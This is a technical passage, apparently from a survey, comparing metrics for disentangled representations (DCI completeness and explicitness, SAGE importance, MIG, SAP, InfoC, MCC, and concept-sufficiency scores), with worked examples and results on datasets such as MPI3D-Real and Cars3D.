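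This concerns only what the probes use. To learn something about the code itself, we also need I = 1, which means the probes predict every concept perfectly. If the probes are linear and the importances are their absolute weights, each concept then equals one variable times one weight. The concept and the variable both have a standard deviation of 1, so the weight is 1 or −1, and the code identifies the concepts up to sign and order.

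If the probes are non-linear, the argument needs two more conditions. Rᵢⱼ must be zero exactly when the probe for concept j does not depend on variable i. Each concept is then a function of one variable, zⱼ = fⱼ(vᵢ). The probes together must also be invertible, so that we can write the variable as a function of the concept. Without invertibility, a probe could compute an object's size as the absolute value of v1, while the sign of v1 encoded something unlabelled, such as whether the object casts a shadow. All the scores would be perfect, but v1 would represent two properties.

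A third result uses explicitness. If the simplest probe is linear and I = E = 1, that probe is already perfect, so each concept is an exact weighted sum of the variables. If K = L as well, the code is an invertible linear transformation of the concepts, as in the earlier scrambled code, where v1 = colour + shape and v2 = colour − shape. Mueller and colleagues use combinations of these scores to diagnose features in language models. They take low completeness as a sign of splitting, and low explicitness as a sign that a concept is present but hard to recover.

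The definitions have to change when there are more variables (L) than concepts (K). Joshi and colleagues say that such a code identifies the concepts if some subset of its variables does, and they ignore the rest. The proof about R extends easily to this case. If disentanglement and completeness are perfect, R has K rows with a single 1 and L − K rows of zeros. But a row of zeros shows only that the probes did not use that variable, which could still contain a second copy of a concept.

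All these results describe one trained model. An identifiability theorem is a stronger claim because it covers every solution a learning method could reach, so perfect scores in one training run don't guarantee that the next run will find the same concepts.

### When zero importance does not mean no dependence

The non-linear result assumes that a zero in R means no dependence. Eastwood and colleagues warn that importance measures based on average performance may violate this assumption. If a variable improves a probe's predictions in some cases and worsens them in others, its average effect can be zero even though the probe uses it.

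The warning applies to one of their own measures. Multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary neural networks, have no built-in measure of importance, so Eastwood and colleagues use SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. SAGE calculates how much a probe's loss falls when the probe gains access to variable i, given that it already has some set S of the others:

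loss(S) − loss(S ∪ {i}).

It then takes a weighted average over all possible sets S. For the variables that the probe doesn't have, the version in DCI-ES fills in values from randomly chosen images and averages the resulting predictions. This is called marginal sampling because it ignores any relationship between the missing variables and the known ones.

A small example shows how the condition fails. Colour and shape are independent and each equals −1 or +1 with equal probability. The code is v1 = shape and v2 = colour + shape. A linear probe predicts colour perfectly as v2 − v1, so it depends on both variables. With marginal sampling, its squared error is as follows:

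| Variables available | Prediction of colour | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| v1 only | −shape | 2 |
| v2 only | colour + shape | 1 |
| v1 and v2 | colour | 0 |

Adding v1 first raises the error from 1 to 2, and adding it after v2 lowers the error from 1 to 0. These changes average to zero, so SAGE gives v1 no importance for colour and v2 all of it. The probe for shape uses only v1. R is therefore a permutation matrix and D = C = I = E = 1, although v2 is a mixture of colour and shape. If importance is instead measured by the absolute weights of the same linear probe, with the variables rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the weights for colour are 1.41 and 1, and the completeness for colour is only 0.02.

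Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, state that marginal SAGE with an ideal predictor meets this kind of condition, giving a variable zero importance if and only if the variable adds no information to the others. The example contradicts this, because its probe makes no errors. Their intuition for the result covers only variables that the predictor ignores. Marginal SAGE does always give those zero importance, as Covert and colleagues show.

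SAGE can also use conditional sampling, which fills in missing values from images that match on the known variables. Covert and colleagues prove that, for an optimal predictor with squared-error or cross-entropy loss, access to another variable then never increases the loss, so contributions cannot cancel. In the example, v1 would get a quarter of the importance for colour. However, conditional sampling has the opposite fault of giving importance to variables that are merely correlated with ones that affect the output. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider two variables with a correlation of 0.6, only one of which affects the output. The other gets about 18 per cent of the total importance if the predictor is ideal and there is no noise.

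Retraining without each variable in turn does not solve the problem either. Covert and colleagues note that if two variables are identical, removing either one makes no difference, so both look unimportant. Permutation importance works better here. It shuffles one variable's values among the images and measures how much performance drops. A perfect probe makes no errors, so shuffling a variable it depends on can only make it worse. For colour in the example, shuffling v1 adds an error of 2 and shuffling v2 adds 4. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a study of motion perception and brain organisation, combines permutation importance with linear regression, after finding that choices in the original set-up, which used lasso or random forests, strongly affected the scores.

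Random forests have a built-in measure, Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on a variable reduce the mixture of labels within the branches of the trees. A split never increases this mixture on the training data, so helpful and harmful effects cannot cancel. Eastwood and colleagues accept the measure as meeting the condition, though the theory is slightly weaker. *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (2016) describes a proof that importance is zero if and only if a variable is irrelevant, but the proof requires fully grown trees, unlimited data and a measure of mixture based on mutual information. According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), irrelevant variables still get zero with the Gini measure, but relevant ones are not guaranteed to get more.

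With limited data, even irrelevant variables can receive high importance. In an example from *Unbiased variable importance for random forests* (2020), the passenger's ID number had the third-highest Gini importance in a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Such stray importance can keep a forest's disentanglement and completeness scores below 1 even when the code is one-to-one.

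### Scores on MPI3D-Real and Cars3D

Eastwood and colleagues tested the extended framework on two datasets. MPI3D-Real contains about a million photographs of a robotic arm holding an object. Seven concepts vary across the photographs: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and two angles of the arm. Cars3D contains about 17,500 computer-drawn images of cars that vary in type and two viewing angles.

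They compared noisy and linearly mixed labels with four representations of the images: a VAE and a β-VAE with ten variables each, a network with 512 variables pretrained to classify photographs (ResNet18), and the raw pixels. The table gives the results with multilayer perceptrons as probes, averaged over three random seeds. Higher is better for all four scores.

| Representation | MPI3D: D | C | I | E | Cars3D: D | C | I | E |
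|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Linearly mixed labels | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Pretrained network | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

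The linearly mixed labels show the difference between the two kinds of simplicity most clearly. Their informativeness and explicitness are perfect to two digits, but no variable has a meaning of its own. The two autoencoders also show this difference, since the β-VAE has three times the VAE's disentanglement on MPI3D-Real, while their explicitness scores differ by only 0.03.

On MPI3D-Real, the VAE and the pretrained network have similar completeness scores, but the effective number of variables per concept is about 7 of 10 for the VAE and about 270 of 512 for the pretrained network. It is about 4 for the β-VAE.

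Explicitness also depends on the type of probe. With random forests, the score for the linearly mixed labels on MPI3D-Real drops from 1.0 to 0.72, because a weighted sum undoes the mixing in one step, whereas a tree that tests one variable at a time needs many splits to approximate that sum. The scale used for capacity also matters, since stretching part of the horizontal axis changes the area. Eastwood and colleagues recalculated explicitness with linear instead of logarithmic scales and found essentially the same rankings, except for raw pixels with multilayer perceptrons.

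The probe can affect disentanglement and completeness much more than that. The next table gives both scores on MPI3D-Real with three types of probe. The middle type, random Fourier features, passes the variables through many randomly chosen wave functions and fits a linear classifier to the results.

| Representation | D: perceptron | D: Fourier | D: forest | C: perceptron | C: Fourier | C: forest |
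|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Pretrained network | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The β-VAE's scores hardly change, but the disentanglement of raw pixels rises from 0.22 with a perceptron to 0.84 with a forest, or from about 4.6 effective concepts per variable to 1.4. The β-VAE is therefore twice as disentangled as the pixels by the perceptron's figures, but less than half as disentangled by the forest's. The pixels score well with the forest even though individual pixels are not good names for concepts, probably because an image has thousands of pixel values, so a forest can choose different ones for each of the seven concepts and rarely needs the same pixel twice. The pixels' completeness of 0.41 gives some indication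 of the problem, but it also looks better than it is, because with that many variables it corresponds to well over a hundred effective pixels per concept.

The type of probe can matter even when the model is perfect. Joshi and colleagues consider a code that copies every concept exactly, where one concept is the cube of another. A linear probe predicts each of these concepts from its own variable, so disentanglement is 1. Boosted trees can predict either concept from either variable, so they spread the importance and the score falls below 1. Researchers nevertheless often publish a single score. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for example, reports only the framework's disentanglement score, calculated with boosted trees. Such a score can rank models within one paper, but comparing it with a score from another type of probe could reverse the order,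 as it does for the pixels and the β-VAE.

### Usefulness and readability

Eastwood and colleagues also tested which scores predict how useful a representation is. They took 30 models trained on MPI3D-Real (autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs, with 10 or 50 variables and five random seeds each) and created 14 tasks. Seven involved predicting a random weighted sum of all the concepts, and seven involved predicting whether one concept was above its median. For each task, they trained a new, simple predictor on each model's variables. They correlated each model's average performance with its scores.

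With multilayer perceptrons, where the simple predictor was linear, the correlation with performance was 0.96 for explicitness, 0.47 for informativeness and 0.15 for disentanglement. For completeness, it was 0.04 on the weighted sums and 0.00 on the yes-or-no tasks. The paper also gives an overall correlation of 0.28 for completeness, which is probably a misprint, since it fits neither these figures nor the p-value of 0.9 beside it. With random forests, the correlations were closer together, at 0.88 for explicitness, 0.80 for disentanglement and 0.70 for completeness. Disentanglement had a slightly higher rank correlation than explicitness (0.81 against 0.78).

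The 0.96 is less impressive than it sounds, because the tasks resemble the score. If a linear probe predicts each concept well, then a suitably weighted sum of its predictions is a good linear prediction of any weighted sum of the concepts. Half of the tasks are to predict such sums, so they test almost the same thing as the left-hand end of the loss-capacity curve. Eastwood and colleagues leave explicitness for other kinds of task to future work.

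A linear predictor can combine many variables as easily as it uses one, so it gains nothing from having each concept in a single variable. A tree probably does gain from this, because it tests one variable at a time. People who try to understand a model by naming its variables are more like the tree, since they also examine variables one by one.

Earlier experiments had found some practical benefit from disentanglement, mainly when data are scarce. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, trained 3,600 networks to solve puzzles similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver works out the missing panel of a pattern. The networks used representations from 360 models, and those with more disentangled representations learned faster from fewer examples. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without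 Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with its own models and confirmed that the benefit appears only with small samples. For reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, Eastwood and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Frederik Träuble and others that found only a weak correlation between disentanglement and performance.

A representation can therefore be very useful to another program but unreadable to a person. An engineer who only wants to train a linear classifier on the representation would do better with the linearly mixed labels, which lose no information, than with the noisy ones. Someone who wants to check what the model encodes about an object's colour would choose the noisy labels, despite their lower informativeness, because they would only have to look at one variable, and that variable represents colour.

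## Compactness, gap scores, matching scores and sufficiency

Reading an object's colour from a single variable requires a code with high completeness. Researchers also use other names for this property and score it in several other ways, and these scores sometimes rank the same models in opposite orders. In research on explaining neural networks, "completeness" can also mean that a set of concepts is enough to recover a model's predictions.

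### Compactness

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call completeness "compactness" and disentanglement "modularity". They developed their criteria at the same time as Eastwood and Williams but independently, and the two sets are nearly the same. They score their third criterion, explicitness, by how well logistic regression, a simple classifier, recovers the concepts from the whole code. This is closer to informativeness than to the later explicitness score E, which measures how much a more powerful probe would help.

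Ridgeway and Mozer's definition of compactness is slightly looser than that of completeness, since it allows a concept to have "only one or a few" variables. They illustrate it with sixteen small codes and mark which are compact, but they offer no formula. They score only modularity and explicitness because they don't regard compactness as part of disentanglement. One of their reasons is that some concepts, such as angles, are better represented by two variables.

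### Gap scores and ratios

Locatello and colleagues point out that scores of this type are computed in two steps. The first fills in a table of how strongly each variable is related to each concept, and the second reduces the table to a number. The completeness score C fills the table with a probe's importances and summarizes each column by its entropy. The alternatives change one or both steps.

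The mutual information gap (MIG) fills the table with mutual information, which measures how much knowing a variable reduces uncertainty about a concept:

I(vᵢ; zⱼ) = H(zⱼ) − H(zⱼ | vᵢ).

Here H(zⱼ) is the entropy of concept j, and H(zⱼ | vᵢ) is the entropy that remains once we know variable i. If half of the objects are blue and half are yellow, colour has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable that always reveals the colour has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and an unrelated variable has none. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) notes that mutual information reaches its maximum for any invertible relationship, so in principle a curved encoding does not lower it.

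Ricky Chen and others introduced MIG in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). For each concept, they subtract the second-highest mutual information from the highest:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [I(v₍₁₎; zⱼ) − I(v₍₂₎; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ),

where v₍₁₎ and v₍₂₎ are the two variables with the most information about concept j. Dividing by the entropy keeps the score between 0 and 1.

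The SAP score (separated attribute predictability), which Abhishek Kumar and others proposed, also uses a gap, but it fills the table with predictability. In the version that Carbonneau and colleagues describe,

SAP = (1/K) Σⱼ [S₍₁₎ⱼ − S₍₂₎ⱼ],

where Sᵢⱼ measures how well variable i predicts concept j by itself, and S₍₁₎ⱼ and S₍₂₎ⱼ are the two highest values for concept j. For a continuous concept, Sᵢⱼ is R², the share of the concept's variance that a straight-line fit explains. For a concept with categories, it is a classifier's accuracy, and the choice of classifier varies. Carbonneau and colleagues use a decision tree and Locatello and colleagues a support vector machine, while Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, mention a random forest. Accuracy also limits the score. An unrelated variable still gives the right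 answer half of the time for a concept with two equally common values, so even a perfect code has a gap of only 0.5.

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, keep the mutual information but replace the gap with a ratio. Their InfoMEC scores cover modularity, explicitness and compactness, and the one for compactness is InfoC:

InfoC = [(1/K) Σⱼ (maxᵢ Nᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Nᵢⱼ) − 1/L] / (1 − 1/L),

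where Nᵢⱼ = I(vᵢ; zⱼ) / H(zⱼ). The ratio compares the most informative variable with the total over all variables. It is 1/L when all L variables are equally informative, so the rest of the formula stretches the range to run from 0 to 1. Before calculating it, Hsu and colleagues remove inactive variables, which for continuous codes means those whose range is less than a twentieth of the largest.

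The table gives these scores for colour alone, using a code with four variables and images in which two colours are equally common. Variable v3 encodes shape, and any variable without another role is noise. The SAP column uses R², and the C column assumes a probe that assigns equal importance to equally useful variables and none to a variable that adds nothing.

| How the code represents colour | C | MIG | SAP | InfoC |
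|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 alone, always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v1 always right, v2 right for 90% of images | 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Two identical copies | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Three identical copies | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Two independent readings, each right for 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

MIG and SAP fall to 0 when two variables tie for first place, so they give the same score to two copies as to three. Carbonneau and colleagues found the same when they compared codes with two and four copies of each concept. C and InfoC keep falling as the number of copies grows. Since shape scores 1 in every row, two copies of colour give the whole code a C of 0.75, an InfoC of 0.67 and a MIG and SAP of 0.5. If v4 were constant instead of noisy, Hsu and colleagues would remove it, and InfoC would be 0.63.

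In the second row, C is perfect because a probe with access to v1 doesn't need v2. MIG, SAP and InfoC are not perfect because they measure each variable separately, and v2 also contains information about colour. Which result is better depends on the purpose, since reading the colour requires only v1, but deleting it from the code requires dealing with v2 as well. Measuring variables separately also misses information carried only by a combination of variables.

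Gap scores also fall when information is missing. If v1 gives the right colour for 90 per cent of images and no other variable encodes colour, colour is not split between variables, but MIG is only 0.53. That is close to the 0.47 in the second row, where v1 is perfect and v2 repeats part of its information. Julka and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. MIG was 0.45 for a one-to-one code that had lost information, and 0.49 for a code that split concepts but had lost no information. Completeness scores correctly ranked the one-to-one code higher, at 0.99 against 0.68.

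When SAP uses straight-line fits, it can also be high even though two variables are equally informative. If a code represents an angle by its sine and cosine, the two variables are equally informative, so MIG is 0. But a straight-line fit on the sine explains about 61 per cent of the variance in the angle, and one on the cosine explains none, so SAP is about 0.6.

None of these scores penalises merging. *FAVAE* (2019), which applies MIG to models of sequences, reports that a large β can gather all the information into one variable and make MIG large, so its experiments exclude such cases. A variant called MIG-sup addresses the problem by calculating the gap between concepts for each variable, and is meant to accompany MIG.

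Researchers still use the original MIG. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) calculates it for variational autoencoders in two ways, using either the mean of the encoder's distribution for each variable or a sample from that distribution. Sampling adds noise, which lowers the score, so a published MIG is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

### Matching scores

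The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs variables with concepts before it scores them. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Ilyes Khemakhem and others as an example of its use. To calculate it, we first find the correlation between every variable and every concept and ignore the signs. We then give each concept a different variable, choosing the pairs that make the total correlation as high as possible, and average over the concepts:

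MCC = (1/K) max_π Σⱼ |corr(v_π(j), zⱼ)|,

where π(j) is the variable paired with concept j.

The pairs have to be chosen together. Suppose v1 has a correlation of 0.7 with colour and 0.6 with shape, while v2 has 0.6 with colour and 0.1 with shape. Taking the highest correlation first pairs v1 with colour and leaves v2 for shape, for an average of 0.4. The opposite pairing averages 0.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility.

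When there are more variables than concepts, the variables left unpaired do not affect MCC. If v1 and v2 are identical copies of colour and v3 encodes shape, the best pairing matches v1 with colour and v3 with shape, and MCC is 1, as it would be without the copy. If v1 and v2 are instead independent readings of colour, each right for 90 per cent of images, each has a correlation of 0.8 with colour, and MCC is 0.9. MIG for colour is 0 in both cases.

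When a code has as many variables as there are concepts, a copy does lower MCC, because it leaves another concept without a variable. For example, if the concepts are colour and shape and both variables encode colour, shape has to be paired with a copy of colour, and MCC is 0.5.

MCC also penalises merging, which completeness does not. In the earlier example, one variable is −3 for blue squares, −1 for blue circles, 1 for yellow squares and 3 for yellow circles. If the other variables are noise, C and MIG are both 1, because each concept depends on only one variable. But MCC can pair that variable with only one concept. Its correlation with colour is 0.89, and shape is paired with a noise variable, with a correlation of 0, so MCC is the average of the two, 0.45.

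A high MCC therefore means that each concept has its own variable that follows it closely, though other variables may follow it too. This makes MCC suitable for the version of identifiability that requires only some subset of the variables to match the concepts. It doesn't show whether changing a single variable would change everything the model encodes about colour.

Ordinary correlation also penalises nonlinear relationships, even when the variable determines the concept exactly. For example, if a concept is uniform between −1 and 1 and the variable equals the concept's cube, the correlation is 0.92. Hsu and colleagues prefer mutual information for this reason.

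### Agreement between the scores

Locatello and colleagues compared scores on more than 14,000 models trained on eight datasets. When they applied the different formulas to the same table, MIG, SAP and the completeness score C always agreed closely, while the disentanglement score D agreed less well with MIG and SAP. This fits the interpretation that MIG and SAP measure completeness. But when they calculated each score the usual way, from its own table, MIG agreed better with D than with SAP, because the values in SAP's table are calculated so differently.

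They also found that their models rarely split a concept without merging others. If most models are either close to one-to-one or thoroughly mixed, disentanglement and completeness rise and fall together, so a score for one looks like a score for the other. Individual models can be exceptions. Locatello and colleagues show two models whose traversals look about equally disentangled. The first has a higher MIG than the second (0.66 versus 0.33) but a lower disentanglement score (0.77 versus 0.94).

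Carbonneau and colleagues tested what would happen if researchers used these scores to tune a model. They trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and code size on each of two datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB (greyscale images of toys), and ranked the models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores tended to rank the models in opposite orders. Two people could therefore choose different models from the same 36, even if they used scores designed to measure the same property.

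They prefer the Eastwood and Williams scores with random forests, despite the drawbacks, partly because forests handle both categorical and continuous values without binning the variables.

Hsu and colleagues are more critical of forests. They recalculated the scores of three models using forests of 100 trees, changing only the maximum depth, and found the scores highly sensitive to it. They warn that disentanglement and completeness are easy to overestimate unless researchers choose the depth that predicts best. In the extreme case, a single tree with one split can use only one variable, so completeness is 1 whatever the code is like. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that overfitting can instead make the scores too low. A completeness score from a forest is therefore hard to trust unless the paper also reports the forest's accuracy on new data and how its depth was set.

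Scores based on mutual information don't depend on tree depth, but they can depend on how the mutual information is estimated. The usual method sorts continuous values into bins, and Hsu and colleagues found that the choice of bins drastically changed InfoC. They instead use a method based on each point's nearest neighbours, and changing its main setting made little difference.

Even with these precautions, InfoC and C often disagree. Across the models that Hsu and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between the two was 0.59, compared with 0.80 for the corresponding disentanglement scores and 0.77 for explicitness and informativeness. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, they compared two models:

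| Model | InfoC | C |
|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, which penalises statistical dependence between variables | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| QLAE, which restricts each variable to ten values | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Hsu and colleagues consider InfoC's order more plausible because they regard the β-TCVAE's penalty as essentially a pressure towards compactness. Their argument rests on what training should achieve, so it is not an independent check of the result. Part of the disagreement may come from the formulas. If four variables have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio in InfoC gives 0.60, while the entropy in C gives 0.32. A model with one dominant variable per concept and many weak ones would therefore score much higher on InfoC than on C.

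Julka and colleagues found further disagreement among scores in 45 models trained on Shapes3D. The Eastwood and Williams scores did not correlate with most of the others, possibly for lack of tuning, and MIG correlated negatively with everything except the compactness part of their own new metric. To compute that part, they take each variable's share of the whole code's information about a concept, then subtract the root mean square of the other shares from the highest one. The result is 0.42 when two of four variables each hold a full copy of the concept, and 0.18 when three do. Like C and InfoC, it therefore distinguishes degrees of splitting, but it adds another scale to a set of scores that were already hard to compare.

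### Completeness as sufficiency

*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines a set of concepts as complete if it is sufficient to recover a trained model's predictions. The paper responds to methods that found concepts important to a model without showing whether anything important was missing. Such methods might find ten concepts that all affect a prediction but leave most of it unexplained.

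Their method begins by choosing a layer of the network. Each extracted concept is a direction in that layer's activations. For each part of an input, such as a patch of an image, the concept's value measures how closely the activations point in its direction, with low values set to 0. A small additional network, g, converts the concept values back into activations, and the rest of the original network makes a prediction from them. The completeness score is

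η = (a_concepts − a_chance) / (a_model − a_chance),

where a_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept values, a_model is the original model's accuracy, and a_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. For example, Yeh and colleagues explained a classifier of film reviews that was right for 90 per cent of reviews. Four concepts had a score of 0.97. With chance at 50 per cent, this means that predictions from the four concepts alone were right for about 89 per cent.

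The score η is closer to informativeness than to C. Both η and informativeness measure how well all the variables together predict a target, but the target for η is the model's task rather than a list of ground-truth concepts. Computing η therefore requires no concept labels, and the number of variables that share a concept doesn't affect it.

In their main test, Yeh and colleagues made images containing up to 15 different shapes, of which only five determined the labels. They searched for five concepts by maximising completeness, with an extra term that favours concepts whose closest image patches resemble one another. Twenty people looked at the ten closest patches for each concept and named the shape they had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with this method, compared with averages of 3.9 for principal component analysis, 3.8 for a standard clustering method and 3.0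 or less for two versions of ACE, an earlier method for finding concepts. The result supports the method as a whole, but only eight people judged each alternative, and people could name the concepts partly because of the extra term, since sufficiency by itself doesn't make a concept recognisable.

A set of concepts can be complete in Eastwood and Williams's sense but not in Yeh and colleagues' sense. Yeh and colleagues describe a network that outputs whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no properties are present. Suppose the properties are "yellow", "circular" and "large", and we have extracted only colour and shape, each as a single variable. C is 1 when measured against a list of those two concepts. But colour and shape alone predict the output no better than chance, so η is 0.

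The reverse case is a network that sorts images into blue and yellow, explained by two variables that mix colour and shape, v1 = colour + shape and v2 = colour − shape. One of the two is positive for every yellow object, and neither is positive for blue objects. The variables therefore recover every prediction, even with negative values set to 0, so η is 1. But a linear probe for colour gives equal weight to both variables, so C is 0 for colour.

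Real explanations can also combine high sufficiency with splitting. Of the four concepts in the film reviews, two respond mainly to negative comments and two mainly to positive ones. If sentiment is the ground-truth concept, it is spread over all four. In another experiment, on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, Yeh and colleagues found 70 concepts, then removed near-duplicates, leaving 53. They needed a separate step for this because a duplicate doesn't lower η.

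Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, point out that η compares predictions with the true labels, not with the model's outputs. Suppose a two-way classifier is wrong for 10 per cent of images, and its concept-based version is wrong for a different 10 per cent. Then η is 1, although the two disagree on a fifth of the images. Kůr and colleagues instead measure model completeness by the smallest error with which any function of the concept values can reproduce the model's outputs.

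They distinguish this from attribution completeness. An attribution assigns each concept a contribution to a particular prediction, and the attribution is complete if the contributions and a fixed baseline b add up to the model's output:

f(x) = b + φ₁(x) + … + φₖ(x).

Model completeness does not guarantee that the variables' contributions sum to the output. Suppose that the output is v1 × v2, both variables are 1, and the baseline is the output when both are 0. The two values fully determine the output, which is 1. If we measure each variable's contribution by inserting only that variable into the baseline, each contribution is 0 and the total is 0. If we instead start with both variables and remove one, each contribution is 1 and the total is 2. Neither total matches the output, because the effect comes from the two variables together.

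Kůr and colleagues prove bounds for both kinds of completeness. They treat the extracted concepts as the middle of an autoencoder, whose decoder reconstructs the layer's activations from the concept values. If the reconstruction is perfect, so is model completeness, since the rest of the network can compute its usual output. Otherwise, the model completeness error is at most the reconstruction error times λ, the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a difference in activations. For attributions, the error can also include a second part from non-additive effects, which is 0 if both the decoder and the rest of the network compute only weighted sums plus constants.

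They tested the bounds on the image classifier ResNet-50, using five types of autoencoder and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. When they fed the reconstructed activations through the rest of the network, the output error was about a quarter of the bound at the last layer and about a tenth at an earlier one. Training new functions to predict the outputs from the concept values reduced this error by at most about 9 per cent, so the concepts themselves probably lacked most of the missing information. With the four linear decoders, the contributions added up to the reconstructed output except for rounding. With the non-linear decoder, the bound on the attribution error was at least hundreds of times too large, so it is of little practical use there.

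## Whether a concept should have exactly one variable

The argument for giving each concept its own variable is practical. People inspect a representation one variable at a time, so a concept that occupies several variables is harder to read, find and change. Some researchers think these difficulties matter less than they seem, and some concepts don't fit into one variable at all.

### The argument for one variable per concept

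A latent traversal, which changes one variable at a time, is informative only if that variable means something by itself. Suppose a network stores the direction an object faces as a cosine and a sine. A cosine of 0.5 fits both 60° and 300°, so the cosine alone doesn't determine the direction. More generally, Mahon and colleagues point out that we may know what a set of variables represents and still be unable to interpret any one of them.

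They also argue that a split concept is hard to find, because one would have to check every subset of the variables. Ten variables have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and 512 variables have about 10¹⁵⁴. But that is the worst case, and if the concepts have labels, a probe trained on all the variables will learn which ones are relevant, so five concepts require only five probes. The search is much harder without labels, especially when variables are informative only in combination. In one of Mahon and colleagues' examples, a concept depends on whether two variables differ, and neither variable alone gives any information about it.

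Splitting a concept across several variables does the most obvious damage when we edit the concept. Suppose that two variables are copies of colour, with −1 for blue and +1 for yellow, and that the decoder uses their average. Changing one copy from −1 to +1 makes the average 0, which is neither colour. Deleting one copy removes no information, since the other still gives the colour. Now suppose that two variables store an object's angle as its cosine and sine. Turning the object from 0° to 90° requires changing the cosine from 1 to 0 and the sine from 0 to 1. If we change only the sine, both variables are 1, which matches no angle and never occurred in the decoder's training.

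Mahon and colleagues call the one-variable ideal "strong disentanglement". Their "weak disentanglement" allows a concept to have several variables, as long as each variable represents only one concept. The weak version requires a perfect disentanglement score, and the strong version also requires a perfect completeness score.

They mostly adopt the strong version, partly because the common metrics and latent traversals already rely on it and partly because they are unsure how to quantify the weak one. These are reasons of convention, and the disentanglement score D already measures the weak version fairly directly. Their more substantial reason is that the weak version is less interpretable. They call it debatable whether weak disentanglement has any advantage over an entangled representation, but it does let us change one concept without changing another. If colour has two variables and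 shape has two others, we can change the colour and leave the shape as it is. In the scrambled code where v1 = colour + shape and v2 = colour − shape, changing either variable alone changes both concepts.

### Angles and the teapot's azimuth

The direction an object faces is the standard counterexample to the strong version. Let f(θ) be the value of a single variable when a teapot faces direction θ, and let

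h(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°).

Let f(θ) be the variable's value when the teapot faces direction θ, and let h(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°). Turning the teapot half way round swaps the two terms, so h(θ + 180°) = −h(θ). If f is continuous, h must be zero at some angle between θ and θ + 180°, and the variable has the same value there as it does when the teapot faces the opposite way. So no single continuous variable can have a different value for every direction, and neural networks usually compute continuous functions, as Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) note in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*.

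A network can come close to representing direction with one variable by confining the problem to a narrow range. For instance, the variable could rise steadily as the direction goes from 0° to 350°, then fall back over the last 10°. A probe that ignores the fall would be right for 97 per cent of directions. But within those 10°, images that look almost identical have very different codes.

Ridgeway and Mozer prefer to encode the direction as (sin θ, cos θ) because this preserves the similarity between directions. If the code is the angle in degrees, 359° and 1° are 358 units apart, while 1° and 3° are 2 units apart. With the sine and cosine, both pairs are 0.035 apart.

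The teapot experiment shows how trained models with ten variables encode azimuth. The table gives their scores for this concept alone, using random forest probes (lower error is better).

| Model | Completeness for azimuth | Effective number of variables | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.31 | 4.9 | 0.36 |
| VAE | 0.44 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| β-VAE | 0.28 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| InfoGAN | 0.59 | 2.6 | 0.25 |

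InfoGAN used three variables to represent azimuth. Eastwood and Williams describe two as resembling a scaled sine and cosine of the azimuth, and the third as resembling a step function. They had expected something like this from any model whose variables have "unwrapped" distributions, such as the normal. In principle, a single variable whose values lie on a circle would be enough, though a network would normally still compute it as two numbers.

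If azimuth needs at least two variables, the highest completeness a model can reasonably get is 1 − log₁₀ 2 = 0.70. InfoGAN's 0.59 is only 0.11 below that, so most of its shortfall from 1 comes from the geometry of the concept. The β-VAE is 0.42 below, a gap that the geometry doesn't explain. But InfoGAN also has the highest error of the three neural networks, so its more concentrated code for azimuth contains less of the information that a random forest can use.

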